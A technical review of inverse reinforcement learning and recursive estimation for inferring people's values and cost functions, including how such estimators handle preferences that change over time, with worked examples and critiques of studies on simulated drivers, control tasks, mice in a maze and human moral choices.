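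The demands of a role can also be mistaken for a person's values. The nurse may be patient with rude people all day because the job requires it. *Data for IRL* proposes comparing contexts. If someone applies a value in one setting but not in another, they may just be following a social norm in the first. This comparison is useful but not decisive, since the nurse might sincerely believe that sick people deserve more patience than rude drivers do.

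Habit is weaker evidence of what someone values now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work that explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning. On that view, a person who has bought the same newspaper for thirty years once found it good enough, and may not have compared it with others since.

People also have preferences about their own preferences. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* gives the example of someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more, and who may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that preferences exist in layers, and that it is unclear which layer a machine should treat as authoritative. A reward fitted to this person's restaurant orders would mix their taste for lamb with their wish to like vegetarian food more.

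### Learning values by name

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then acts. IRL normally recovers only the combined result. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to recover the separate standards and their weights.

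They start from a list of named values. Each value gets an alignment function, which scores how well an option or a trajectory serves it. Together these functions are the grounding, which fixes what the names mean in a particular setting. An agent's value system is its ranking of the options when it takes all the values together, and they represent this ranking by a weighted sum of the scores. Here is their example of a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability:

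| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value they consider more important. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weights are meaningful only together with the units. If we halved all the sustainability scores and kept the same weights, the city centre would win, with a score of −4.6 against the motorway's −4.8.

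The method learns what each value means, called its grounding, from pairs of trajectories with a judgement of how much better one serves that value than the other. It then holds the groundings fixed and uses maximum entropy IRL to find which weights on the values best explain an agent's behaviour. Only the weights therefore come from demonstrations. People have to supply the list of values and the judgements, and they have to agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that people may disagree. For example, one person may understand fairness as balanced give and take, and another as an equal division of work.

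In the first of two simulations used to test the method, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, regardless of the consequences). Evacuating people from a fierce fire scores high on proximity but may score low on professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter. For six agents that weighted these values differently, the method recovered every weight to within 0.002.

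In the second simulation, drivers cross part of the Shanghai road network, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The recovered rewards led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, but the weights sometimes differed a lot. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, wrongly implying that the driver cared about sustainability.

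Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can produce the same trips. In their results, the driver who ignored sustainability and another who weighted all three values equally had almost identical average scores on every value. How the agents chose probably mattered too. The drivers always took their best route, whereas the firefighters chose with the kind of noise that the algorithm assumes, and such noise shows how strong a preference is.

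The wrong weights did little harm in that city. On average, the recovered rewards ranked the driver's preferred trip higher in at least 95 per cent of random pairs. The wrong weights would matter more if a new road were slow but saved a lot of fuel.

Both tests were also easier than real life. The simulated agents' rewards were weighted sums of the listed values and nothing else, so strict priorities and thresholds could not arise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also fitted the weights to each agent's exact policy instead of a limited set of trajectories. Even so, the method makes a recovered reward much easier to read because its parts have names.

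### An expert who knows that someone is watching

All of this assumes that experts behave as they would if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, drops that assumption and describes a game in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's reward, which only the human knows. Ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if no robot existed. In the game, the human has a reason to act differently because, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, informative behaviour makes the robot more helpful later. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting optimally in isolation is suboptimal in this game, and that the best solution may involve active teaching.

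To see why, suppose the commuter has a lateness penalty of 200 minutes and is training a car to do the driving. On ordinary mornings the commuter takes the river road, from which the car learns only that the penalty exceeds 20. The river road is about to close, leaving the motorway and a 60-minute detour that never makes the commuter late. A car that estimates the penalty at 50 will use the motorway, which for this commuter is equivalent to 26 + 0.2 × 200 = 66 minutes a morning, 6 more than the detour. If the commuter drives the detour once while the river road is still open, that trip takes 30 minutes longer than necessary, but it teaches the car to use the detour after the closure. This saves 6 minutes each morning, which makes up for the longer trip after five mornings.

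The lesson works only if the car treats it as a lesson. If the car assumes an ordinary trip to work by an optimal driver, a dislike of being late can't by itself explain the detour, because the river road is faster and equally reliable. The car will infer that the commuter enjoys the detour enough to outweigh at least 30 minutes, and may start taking it every day. If the car treats the trip as a lesson, it can infer that the commuter prefers the detour to the motorway, which puts the penalty above 170 minutes.

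The car can also make the opposite mistake if it treats the drive as a lesson when the commuter is only driving to work. It may then infer from the absence of a detour that the penalty is below 170. A teacher's behaviour depends on the reward and on what the teacher thinks the learner doesn't know, so the observer has to model both. In this case, the commuter could also just tell the car.

An opponent has a reason to hide their preferences. A developer who wants one of two neighbouring plots may visit both equally often, so that the owner of the preferred plot doesn't raise the price. An observer who assumes the visits reflect the developer's preferences will infer that the developer is indifferent. If the developer hid the preference perfectly, the visits would be the same whichever plot they wanted, and no number of visits would reveal it.

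However, the developer has to spend time on a plot they don't want in order to hide their goal, and eventually has to buy one of the two. Expensive, final choices such as the purchase are therefore better evidence of the goal than early visits. The observer can also discount the visits, but the developer may expect this and change the pattern again. The developer and the owner want different prices, so no pair of policies is best for both, unlike in the cooperative game, where the two sides share a payoff. The observer therefore can't use such a pair to interpret the visits.

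Many people who know they are being recorded are neither teachers nor opponents. A driver whose insurer tracks sudden braking may drive gently to get a lower premium. An observer who doesn't know about the tracking could easily mistake this for concern about other people's safety.

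## How can a cost function be updated one demonstration at a time?

A car that learns its owner's priorities by watching gets a new demonstration every morning. Most of the methods described so far fit a reward to a finished collection of trajectories, so the car would have to refit the reward to all the trips recorded so far each time it added one more morning. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review of research on inferring the objective behind recorded decisions, points out that an observer working this way must solve a larger problem from scratch in every round. After a working year of 250 mornings, the car would have processed 31,375 mornings' worth of trips, counting repeats, even if each fit needed only one pass through the data.

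The delay is worst when the observer has to respond while the expert is still acting, for example when two cars merge into one lane. Even so, *SCaLE* (2026) describes learning from a stored dataset as the dominant approach in both IRL and inverse optimal control.

### Predict, compare, correct

Recursive estimation updates an estimate from the previous estimate and the newest observation, without reprocessing old data. Its best-known form is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Four years later, he asked which controllers are optimal for some cost. NASA used the filter to navigate the Apollo missions (Humpherys, Redd and West, 2012, *A Fresh Look at the Kalman Filter*).

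The filter stores an estimate $\hat\theta$ and its variance $P$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. When a new reading $y$ with error variance $R$ arrives, the filter computes

$$K = \frac{P+Q}{P+Q+R}, \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + K\,(y - \hat\theta), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)(P+Q)$$

$K$ is the gain, the share of the surprise $y - \hat\theta$ used to correct the estimate. $Q$ is the process noise, which sets how much the unknown quantity may move between readings in the filter's model.

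Suppose the car estimates the commuter's lateness penalty at 40 minutes, with a variance of 100, and each week of trips gives a reading with an error variance of 300. With $Q$ set to zero for now, a first reading of 60 has a gain of 100/400, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way from 40 to 60, reaching 45, and the variance falls to 75. Two more readings of 60 raise the estimate to 48 and then 50. A batch calculation that weighs the starting estimate against all three readings also gives 50, but the filter doesn't need to store the readings.

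The gain falls from 1/4 to 1/5 to 1/6, so each new reading gets less weight than the one before. If $Q$ is 25, the variance rises from 75 back to 100 before each new reading, and the gain stays at 1/4. The three readings then take the estimate to 51.6, and the variance never falls below 75.

Humpherys and colleagues explain why the old readings are unnecessary. The best estimate minimises a sum of squared errors, and each new reading adds one term to the sum:

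$$J_k(\theta) = J_{k-1}(\theta) + j_k(\theta)$$

The old estimate is already at the minimum of $J_{k-1}$, where the slope is zero, so only the new term can shift it. Newton's method uses a function's slope and curvature to step towards its minimum, and for a sum of squares one step reaches it exactly. $P$ is the inverse of the curvature. After many readings the sum curves steeply, so one more term barely moves its minimum.

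### Filtering an expert's movements

Nobody receives direct readings of a lateness penalty. An observer sees states and actions, and has to work out what they imply about the cost. Zhao and Molloy (2024), in *Extended Kalman Filtering for Recursive Online Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control*, treat what the observer sees at time $t$ as a noisy measurement of the cost parameters $\theta$:

$$y_t = F_t\, g_t(\theta) + v_t$$

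Here $g_t(\theta)$ is the state and action that would be optimal at time $t$ for someone with those parameters, $F_t$ picks out the parts the observer can see, and $v_t$ is measurement noise. At each step, the filter solves the forward problem for its current estimate to predict what the expert will do, then corrects $\theta$ by a gain times the difference between the new measurement and the prediction.

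The function $g_t$ is usually curved, so the method uses an extended Kalman filter, which replaces it with a straight line near the current estimate. In the earlier thermostat example, for the room where $a = b = 1$, suppose the weight on energy is fixed at 1 and the weight $q$ on discomfort is unknown. The observer estimates $q$ at 0.5, with a variance of 0.09. The room is 2 degrees too cold, so the observer expects 1 degree of heating but measures 1.2, with a noise variance of 0.01. Near the current estimate, each extra 0.1 in $q$ adds about 0.067 degrees of heating. The filter multiplies the 0.2-degree difference between measured and expected heating by a gain of 1.2, which raises the estimate by 0.24 to 0.74.

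If the measurement were exact, $q$ would be 0.9. The straight line gives 0.8, and the filter moves its estimate only four-fifths of the way to that value because the measurement might be wrong. Later measurements can correct these errors, but Humpherys and colleagues warn that the extended filter is generally biased and works well only where the straight line is a good approximation.

Zhao and Molloy's assumptions are demanding. The observer knows the deterministic environment, the starting state, the length of the task and the form of the cost, and has only a few parameters left to estimate. The expert is optimal, the parameters never change and the noise is Gaussian. On these assumptions, they prove that the average squared error stays below a bound that falls exponentially to a fixed floor as the effect of the first guess fades. The proof also requires a first guess close enough to the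 truth and measurements that keep supplying information about the parameters. The last condition would fail for a commuter who never has to choose between speed and punctuality.

The proof also requires $Q$ to stay above zero, even though the parameters are constant. Zhao and Molloy acknowledge that $Q$ has no statistical justification here and is a setting the user tunes.

They tested the filter on five simulated machines, from a pendulum with two unknown parameters to a landing rocket with five. The estimates converged on the true parameters with negligible error, although the measurement noise was very small. For the pendulum, the filter also succeeded when given only the states, though a little more slowly. This is direct evidence that a recursive method can recover a cost function when the assumed family of functions contains the true one.

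### Other ways to keep up

Zhao and Molloy's filter solves two control problems for each measurement, one of them in a simple linear-quadratic form. *LUCIDGames*, an earlier paper by Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), avoids derivatives by solving the forward problem for several trial values of the parameters. In Zhao and Molloy's comparison, this approach needed $2N+1$ solutions for $N$ parameters, or 11 for the rocket, and was much slower. However, Le Cleac'h and colleagues had a harder task, because their simulated car estimates other drivers' cost weights while driving among them. In a game with three players, it does so 40 times a second.

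An observer can also avoid solving the forward problem during estimation. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, put the observed states and actions into the continuous-time version of Bellman's equation. With suitable features, this equation is linear in the unknown weights, so each observation gives linear equations and the ordinary Kalman correction can update the weights. They fix one weight by hand because an observer cannot infer the scale of the cost from behaviour.

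Some methods stay fast by limiting the size of the problem or the amount of stored data. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) solves an optimisation problem that stays the same size as the trajectory gets longer, whereas in earlier methods the problem grew in proportion to the trajectory's length. *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (2018) estimates the cost function together with a model of an unknown environment, and discards stored data as that model improves.

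In all these methods, an engineer chooses the form of the cost or the features in advance. A neural network would remove much of that work. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes how extended Kalman filters can train neural networks in a single pass. There, the filter can compare each prediction with an observed value, which isn't possible for a cost network because its correct output is never observed.

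### The logarithm of a sum

Ghanem, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to update a neural-network cost after every observation. They start from the loss that guided cost learning minimises. For $N$ demonstrations and $N$ sampled trajectories, it is the average cost of the demonstrations plus the logarithm of the average weight of the samples, where each sample has the weight

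$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{samp}}))}{q(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})}$$

The first part of the loss is a sum with one term per demonstration, which suits a recursive method. The second part is the logarithm of a sum, so the effect of a new sample depends on all the earlier ones. A sample with a weight of 1 raises the logarithm by 0.69 if the earlier weights add up to 1, but by only 0.01 if they add up to 99. Every change in $\theta$ also changes the old weights, so the observer would have to keep the old samples and recompute their weights.

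Moving the logarithm inside the sum would solve the problem, since each sample would then have its own term. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the swap produces a lower bound. That is the wrong side, because pushing down a lower bound need not push down the loss. Ghanem and colleagues therefore use a reverse version of the inequality, which holds if every $w_i$ lies between two positive numbers $a$ and $b$:

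$$\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log w_i + \log\frac{(a+b)^2}{4ab}$$

The logarithm of $w_i$ is simply $-c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{samp}}) - \log q(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})$. If we treat the sampling policy as fixed and drop everything that does not depend on $\theta$, what remains to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UB}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\Big]$$

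So the learner makes the expert's behaviour cheap and its own behaviour expensive, one pair at a time.

The last step requires the cost to have fixed bounds. If the cost is bounded and the sampling probabilities are bounded away from zero, the same $a$ and $b$ work for every $\theta$ and the extra term is constant. Otherwise the extra term could grow as $\theta$ changes, and lowering the difference might not lower the bound. Fixed bounds on the cost also stop the new loss from falling without limit. Whenever the expert's behaviour has a lower cost than the learner's, doubling the cost function doubles the gap and lowers the loss, and without bounds this could be repeated indefinitely.

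A valid bound can still be loose. If the sampled trajectories are equally probable and their costs differ by at most 1, the extra term is 0.24. If the costs can differ by up to 10, the term is 8.6, and the $\theta$ that minimises the bound may be far from the one that minimises the original loss.

In the gradient of the original loss, a sampled trajectory counts in proportion to its weight $w_i$, which corrects for a policy that produces some trajectories too often. The gradient of the new loss counts all samples equally, so it loses this correction. The two gradients agree when the policy already produces trajectories with the probabilities that the current cost implies, because the weights are then all equal. The method therefore depends on keeping the policy close to those probabilities as the cost changes.

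### The update

Ghanem and colleagues add a penalty for moving the parameters between steps:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\theta_i - \theta_{i-1})^\top Q^{-1} (\theta_i - \theta_{i-1})$$

They then apply the Newton step from Humpherys and colleagues to the total. Writing $\nabla c$ for the slopes of the cost with respect to the parameters and $\nabla^2 c$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the result is

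$$P_i = \Big[(P_{i-1}+Q)^{-1} + \nabla^2 c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - \nabla^2 c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\Big]^{-1}$$

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - P_i\Big[\nabla c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - \nabla c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\Big]$$

The difference in slopes serves as the surprise, and $P$ as the gain. $P$ sets the step size for each parameter, so there is no learning rate to choose. A larger $Q$ lets the estimate move more freely and keeps $P$ from shrinking towards zero. The derivation treats the expert's cost as fixed, so $Q$ does not represent change in the expert's aims.

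The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give the cost network random parameters.
2. At the start of each episode, reset the learner's policy and the matrices $P$ and $Q$, but keep the cost parameters.
3. Observe one step of the expert's behaviour and take one step from the learner's policy.
4. Compute the first and second derivatives of the cost at both steps.
5. Update $P$ and $\theta$.
6. Improve the policy against the new cost, and return to step 3 until the episode ends.

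For step 6, Ghanem and colleagues use a planner that tests hundreds or thousands of candidate action sequences in a model of the environment and favours those with low cost. It replans at every step, which helps the policy keep up with changes to the cost function.

In an ordinary Kalman filter, new data can only reduce $P$. Here the new term is a difference between two second derivatives and can be negative. $P$ then grows, or can even turn negative in some direction, which moves the parameters in the wrong direction. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, both second derivatives are zero and $P$ grows by $Q$ at every step. With the starting values that Ghanem and colleagues chose, 0.01 for $P$ and 0.0001 for $Q$, $P$ would triple over an episode of 200 steps, however informative the demonstrations were. $P$ therefore should not be read as a measure of how well the observer knows the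 expert's cost, although they describe it as the uncertainty in the parameters.

Full second derivatives also require a lot of computation and memory. The cost networks for the control tasks have two hidden layers of 16 units. For the simplest task, which has four state variables, that makes about 370 parameters, so $P$ has about 136,000 entries. The time to invert such a matrix grows roughly with the cube of the number of parameters. For a reward with 360 million parameters, like the one for Google Maps, $P$ would have more than $10^{17}$ entries, so a method of this kind would need an approximation.

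Even the small networks did not run in real time. An episode of the simplest task simulates 3 seconds of motion in 150 steps, but it took about 30 seconds to run on a powerful graphics processor. Rival methods took similar times.

### Tests on control tasks

Ghanem and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated tasks with known rewards. They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded the states, but not the actions, from a single trajectory. Every training episode replayed this trajectory, so the learner received the same demonstration step by step each time, not a series of new demonstrations.

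The score is the learner's true reward as a share of the expert's, averaged over all training episodes and 12 runs with different random seeds. The method scored 0.993 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.68 on MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill) and 0.496 on HalfCheetah (a running robot). On Hopper (a one-legged robot), it effectively tied with the best competing method, scoring 0.803 against 0.799.

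Because the score is averaged over training, it favors methods that learn quickly. A slow method scores badly even if its final policy is just as good, so a score of 0.68 does not necessarily mean that the final policy was worse than the expert's. The measure is reasonable for online methods, which are meant to learn quickly, but it shows how fast the learner improved more clearly than how good it became.

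The rivals normally update after each episode, which puts them at a disadvantage in a race of this kind. Ghanem and colleagues therefore also ran versions that updated after every expert sample:

| Method, updating after every sample | CartPole | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.81 | 0.01 |
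| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Recursive deep IRL | 0.99 | 0.49 |

On CartPole, the switch hurt the first three rivals, which had scored between 0.92 and 0.95 with their usual updates. On HalfCheetah, where their scores had been below zero, it helped them slightly. The CartPole result is good evidence that updating after each sample works better with the recursive method than with ordinary gradient steps. The HalfCheetah result is less certain because the reported spread, 0.59 for the recursive method and 0.75 for the best rival, was larger than the gap between their scores.

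The improvement seems to come from the Newton-style update rather than the simplified loss. When Ghanem and colleagues minimised the same loss with Adam, a standard gradient method, the results were close to those of guided cost learning.

### An adversary's radar

The method is intended to infer an adversary's goals in fields such as cybersecurity and military planning. In the test closest to this purpose, a radar follows a target that flies in a straight line. The radar moves to maximise its Fisher information, a measure of how precisely its signals can locate the target. The target sees only the radar's positions and tries to learn from them the reward that the radar is maximising. Over five runs, the recursive method averaged 924.78 on the radar's true reward, compared with 423.49 for guided cost learning, 196.53 for adversarial IRL and 153.05 for adversarial imitation.

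The difference is large, but the radar was an easy adversary because its behavior was not designed to hide its reward. A real opponent who expected to be watched could hide their goal, like the developer who visits both plots.

### What a high score leaves open

In both sets of tests, the score is the true reward the learner earned in the environment where it watched the expert. Many costs lead to the same behaviour there, so a learner can match the expert perfectly with a cost that would fail in other environments. Zhao and Molloy could compare their estimates with the true parameters. Ghanem and colleagues compared behaviour, so their results support the claim that the method imitates quickly, but not the claim that it identifies the expert's cost.

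The learner also earned its score while the expert's steps were still arriving. A cost that only drew the learner towards the expert's last position could score well but be useless once those steps stopped. A stricter test would freeze the learned cost, change the environment and train a new policy, as Finn and colleagues did with the almond-pouring robot.

The experts in these tests also kept the same reward throughout. A method that updates after every observation could in principle detect a change in someone's priorities, but these tests could not show whether it does.

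## Can such an estimator follow preferences that change?

A recursive estimator can follow a changing preference if its user sets it up to allow for change, but it is then less accurate whenever the preference stays constant. A morning from last year is as informative as this morning if the commuter's lateness penalty never changes; otherwise, it is evidence about a preference the commuter may no longer have.

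### Refining and tracking

In a Kalman filter, the process noise $Q$ determines how quickly old data lose their influence. Suppose a single preference is 0 for 99 observations and then jumps to 1. The prior variance and the noise variance of each observation are both 1, and to keep the arithmetic simple, every observation happens to equal the true preference.

With $Q = 0$, the filter's estimate is the average of all observations so far, with its prior mean of 0 counted as one more observation. Ten observations after the jump, the estimate is 10/110, or 0.09. Over those ten observations, the filter's reported variance falls from 0.010 to 0.009, even though the estimate is off by more than nine of the filter's own standard deviations.

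With $Q = 0.05$, the variance stops falling once each observation removes as much uncertainty as the process noise adds. The gain $K$ then settles at the positive solution of

$$K^2 + QK - Q = 0$$

which is 0.2. After $n$ observations the estimate has covered $1 - 0.8^n$ of the jump, or 0.89 after ten. The filter without process noise would need about 830 observations to get that far. The drawback is that the tracking filter keeps reacting to noise when nothing has changed. Its error variance in quiet times is $K/(2-K)$, or 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the other filter just before the jump.

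| Process noise | Gain at the jump | Estimate ten observations later | Error variance in quiet times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The best row depends on how often the preference jumps and how much harm an error does. Other recursive methods face the same choice. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) describes an algorithm that keeps its step size constant instead of shrinking it, so that it can track a reward that jumps. The algorithm doesn't require the law that governs the jumps, which appears only in the convergence analysis.

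A filter can also test whether its prediction errors keep falling on the same side. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an average of ten observations that is 1 above a settled estimate is about three standard deviations from what noise alone would produce. That is good evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what changed.

### Drift or noise?

Suppose an observer sees $y_t = \theta_t + v_t$, where the preference $\theta_t$ wanders and the noise $v_t$ is independent from one morning to the next. We can write the same observations as

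$$y_t = \theta_0 + \big[(\theta_t - \theta_0) + v_t\big]$$

In this second account, the preference stays at $\theta_0$ and the bracketed term is noise that drifts, like a mood that lasts for weeks. The two accounts assign the same probability to any given record, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An observer can estimate $Q$ from a long record by assuming that the noise is independent from one morning to the next, but that assumption rules out the second account from the start. The choice matters because a machine should serve $\theta_t$ under the first account and $\theta_0$ under the second.

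Process noise also adds uncertainty wherever behaviour gives no information. Suppose the filter includes a weight for how much the commuter likes trains, but there is no railway yet. With $Q = 0.05$, the variance of that weight grows by 0.05 every morning, from 1 to 6 over 100 mornings.

Updating an estimate recursively therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity of a fixed reward. Letting the reward vary makes it worse because, as Shehab and colleagues point out, ambiguity can then arise at every time step. Someone with the same habits all week could love going to the café on Monday and hate it on Tuesday, as long as the reward for walking on to work changes to compensate.

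### Changes that only look like changes of preference

Suppose the commuter has a steady lateness penalty of 40 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.1, and hears a false rumour about roadworks. The commuter now believes that the motorway jams on 30 per cent of days instead of 20, so the motorway seems 11 minutes worse than the river road instead of 4. The commuter takes the river road on 75 per cent of mornings instead of 60. An observer who still assumes a belief of 20 per cent will conclude that the penalty has risen from 40 to 75. A tracking filter would follow this apparent rise, even though the penalty has not changed.

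Growing skill has a similar effect, because a beginner's choices change while their aims stay the same. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) proposes modelling the expert as someone who is still learning. In several test domains, learning experts revealed more than those with settled behaviour, because their early choices separated rewards that settled behaviour could not. In most cases the inference worked well even with the wrong settings for how the expert learns. However, the observer still has to know that the expert is learning and not changing their mind.

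Lapses of attention are harder to separate from changes in preference. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) models an animal as switching between several fixed rewards. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to nine thirsty mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The correct side switched each time a mouse had mastered it. The method found three "intentions", which they named exploitation, disengaged and exploration, and under which the mice chose correctly 86, 64 and 56 per cent of the time. The mice may well have wanted water throughout, but the method assumes that each choice is Boltzmann-rational under one of the rewards, so it has to describe a lapse of attention as a different reward.

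### Thirsty mice in a maze

Much of the work on rewards that change over time comes from neuroscience, and several studies use the same recordings of mice moving freely in the dark for seven hours through a maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one end point, while another ten were not thirsty and had no water port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled a mouse's reward at time $t$ as a weighted sum of a few maps, each of which gives every place $s$ in the maze a fixed reward $u_k(s)$:

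$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_k, \quad \epsilon_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ follow a random walk, so $\sigma^2$ is the process noise variance. Ashwood and colleagues chose $\sigma^2$ by trying many values and keeping the one that best predicted held-out trajectories.

Fitting 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice produced two reward maps, one rewarding the water port and the other the way home. Water was worth more at first, but home was worth more after about six seconds. The other group's 207 trajectories produced a home map and a map that rewarded exploring. Both fits predicted held-out trajectories far better than methods with a fixed reward.

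The method needs over a hundred trajectories that all share one time course. To get similar trajectories, Ashwood and colleagues first grouped them with a clustering algorithm, which also removed roughly the first 25 from each mouse, recorded while the mouse was still learning the maze. So the method recovers a change that repeats on every trip. A commuter who has a child and stops caring about punctuality changes only once, which leaves no repetitions to average over.

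The mice's preferences may not even have changed. If the state included thirst and tiredness, a single fixed reward for drinking when thirsty and resting when tired might explain the same trips.

### Gradual change or sudden switches

Zhu and colleagues replaced the random walk with sudden switches and predicted the same mice's behavior better. They concluded that animals switch goals in steps. They also simulated an expert that switched abruptly and varied the random walk's noise setting from 0.01 to 10. With enough data, the setting made little difference, and raising it did not make the gradual-drift model a good model of switching.

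In the simulation, their method already predicted better when both methods had only one reward, so additional rewards cannot explain all of its advantage. The comparison in mice is more persuasive, because adding a second reward helped their method much more than it helped the random walk. Averages over many trips cannot show whether preferences change gradually or abruptly, since abrupt switches at different moments also average out to a smooth curve.

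Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, dropped the clustering and used 238 stretches of 500 steps, whereas earlier studies used stretches of about 20. They let the chance of a switch depend on the mouse's location, and the reward depend on its previous location. The previous location matters because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had reason to leave. Their model found water, home and exploration modes without using the locations of the port or the entrance as inputs. In a second set of recordings, of mice wandering an empty arena, the dependence on the previous location made predictions worse, so the right model of change can differ between two experiments on the same species.

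The newest model in this line, from *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), uses a small recurrent neural network to summarise everything the expert has done so far, so it can pick up causes that build up slowly, such as fatigue. On held-back trajectories from the maze data, it reached a log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model (closer to zero is better).

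Sheng and colleagues also applied it to recordings of people steering a robot arm and found four phases: approach, grasp, carry and idle. But someone who reaches for a cup, grips it and carries it to a shelf has arguably had one goal throughout, so the earlier phases may again be steps toward that goal that look like separate goals.

These methods all work on finished recordings, so they can use the mouse's later behavior to infer when its goal changed. A car choosing a road as it drives can use only the data collected so far.

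### Slower changes in people

In *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) inferred the priorities behind the historical operation of Lake Como from a fixed set of records, treating the operator's intentions as changing over decades under outside pressures. One way to analyse such a record is to divide it into periods, fit a reward to each and keep the division that makes the whole record most probable. Fifty years of data contain 1,275 possible periods of consecutive whole years, and the observer still has to decide how many changes to allow. If the climate or the demand for water also changed, the observer has to model those changes too, or the method will attribute their effects to the operator's priorities.

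Recent tests of adaptive assistants mostly simulate the change in preferences, and the assistants learn from feedback instead of demonstrations. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews for a user whose interest moves gradually from one aspect of a product to another. The system's estimate of the user's preferences lagged behind the change. A version that included some randomness in choosing which evidence to show recovered better than one that always showed what seemed best, perhaps because the latter kept showing the user what they used to like.

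In *PEARL* (2026), the preferences of three-quarters of the simulated users changed rapidly during the first three rounds and then settled. Every method did much worse while preferences were changing. By the tenth round, the method that had kept exploring scored 3.6 points higher than one that always took the option that looked best. *PEARL* did not test preferences that drift indefinitely, on the grounds that real ones settle down.

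*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of why exploring helps. A household assistant asks what Avery's favourite drink is and stores the answer, "herbal tea", but Avery later comes to prefer coffee. An assistant that asks only when its memory is empty will not ask again, much as a filter whose gain has fallen almost to zero barely responds to new data.

Data from real people are messier. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. That figure combines changes between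 sessions with changes within one session, which are more likely to be noise.

Models trained on each person's answers made more errors for people with less stable preferences. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, the error of a model trained on one session mostly grew over time. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they really thought, and a machine should follow the change only in the second case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which it is from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

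### Whose preference should the machine serve?

Even a perfect record of someone's changing preferences wouldn't settle which of them to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger.

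An engineer who sets a filter's process noise $Q$ partly decides, without meaning to, how well it follows changing preferences. With $Q = 0$, every past observation has equal weight, so the machine acts on an average of Alice's preferences over time. If the gain is 0.2, the last three observations carry about half the weight, and the machine acts mostly on her recent preferences.

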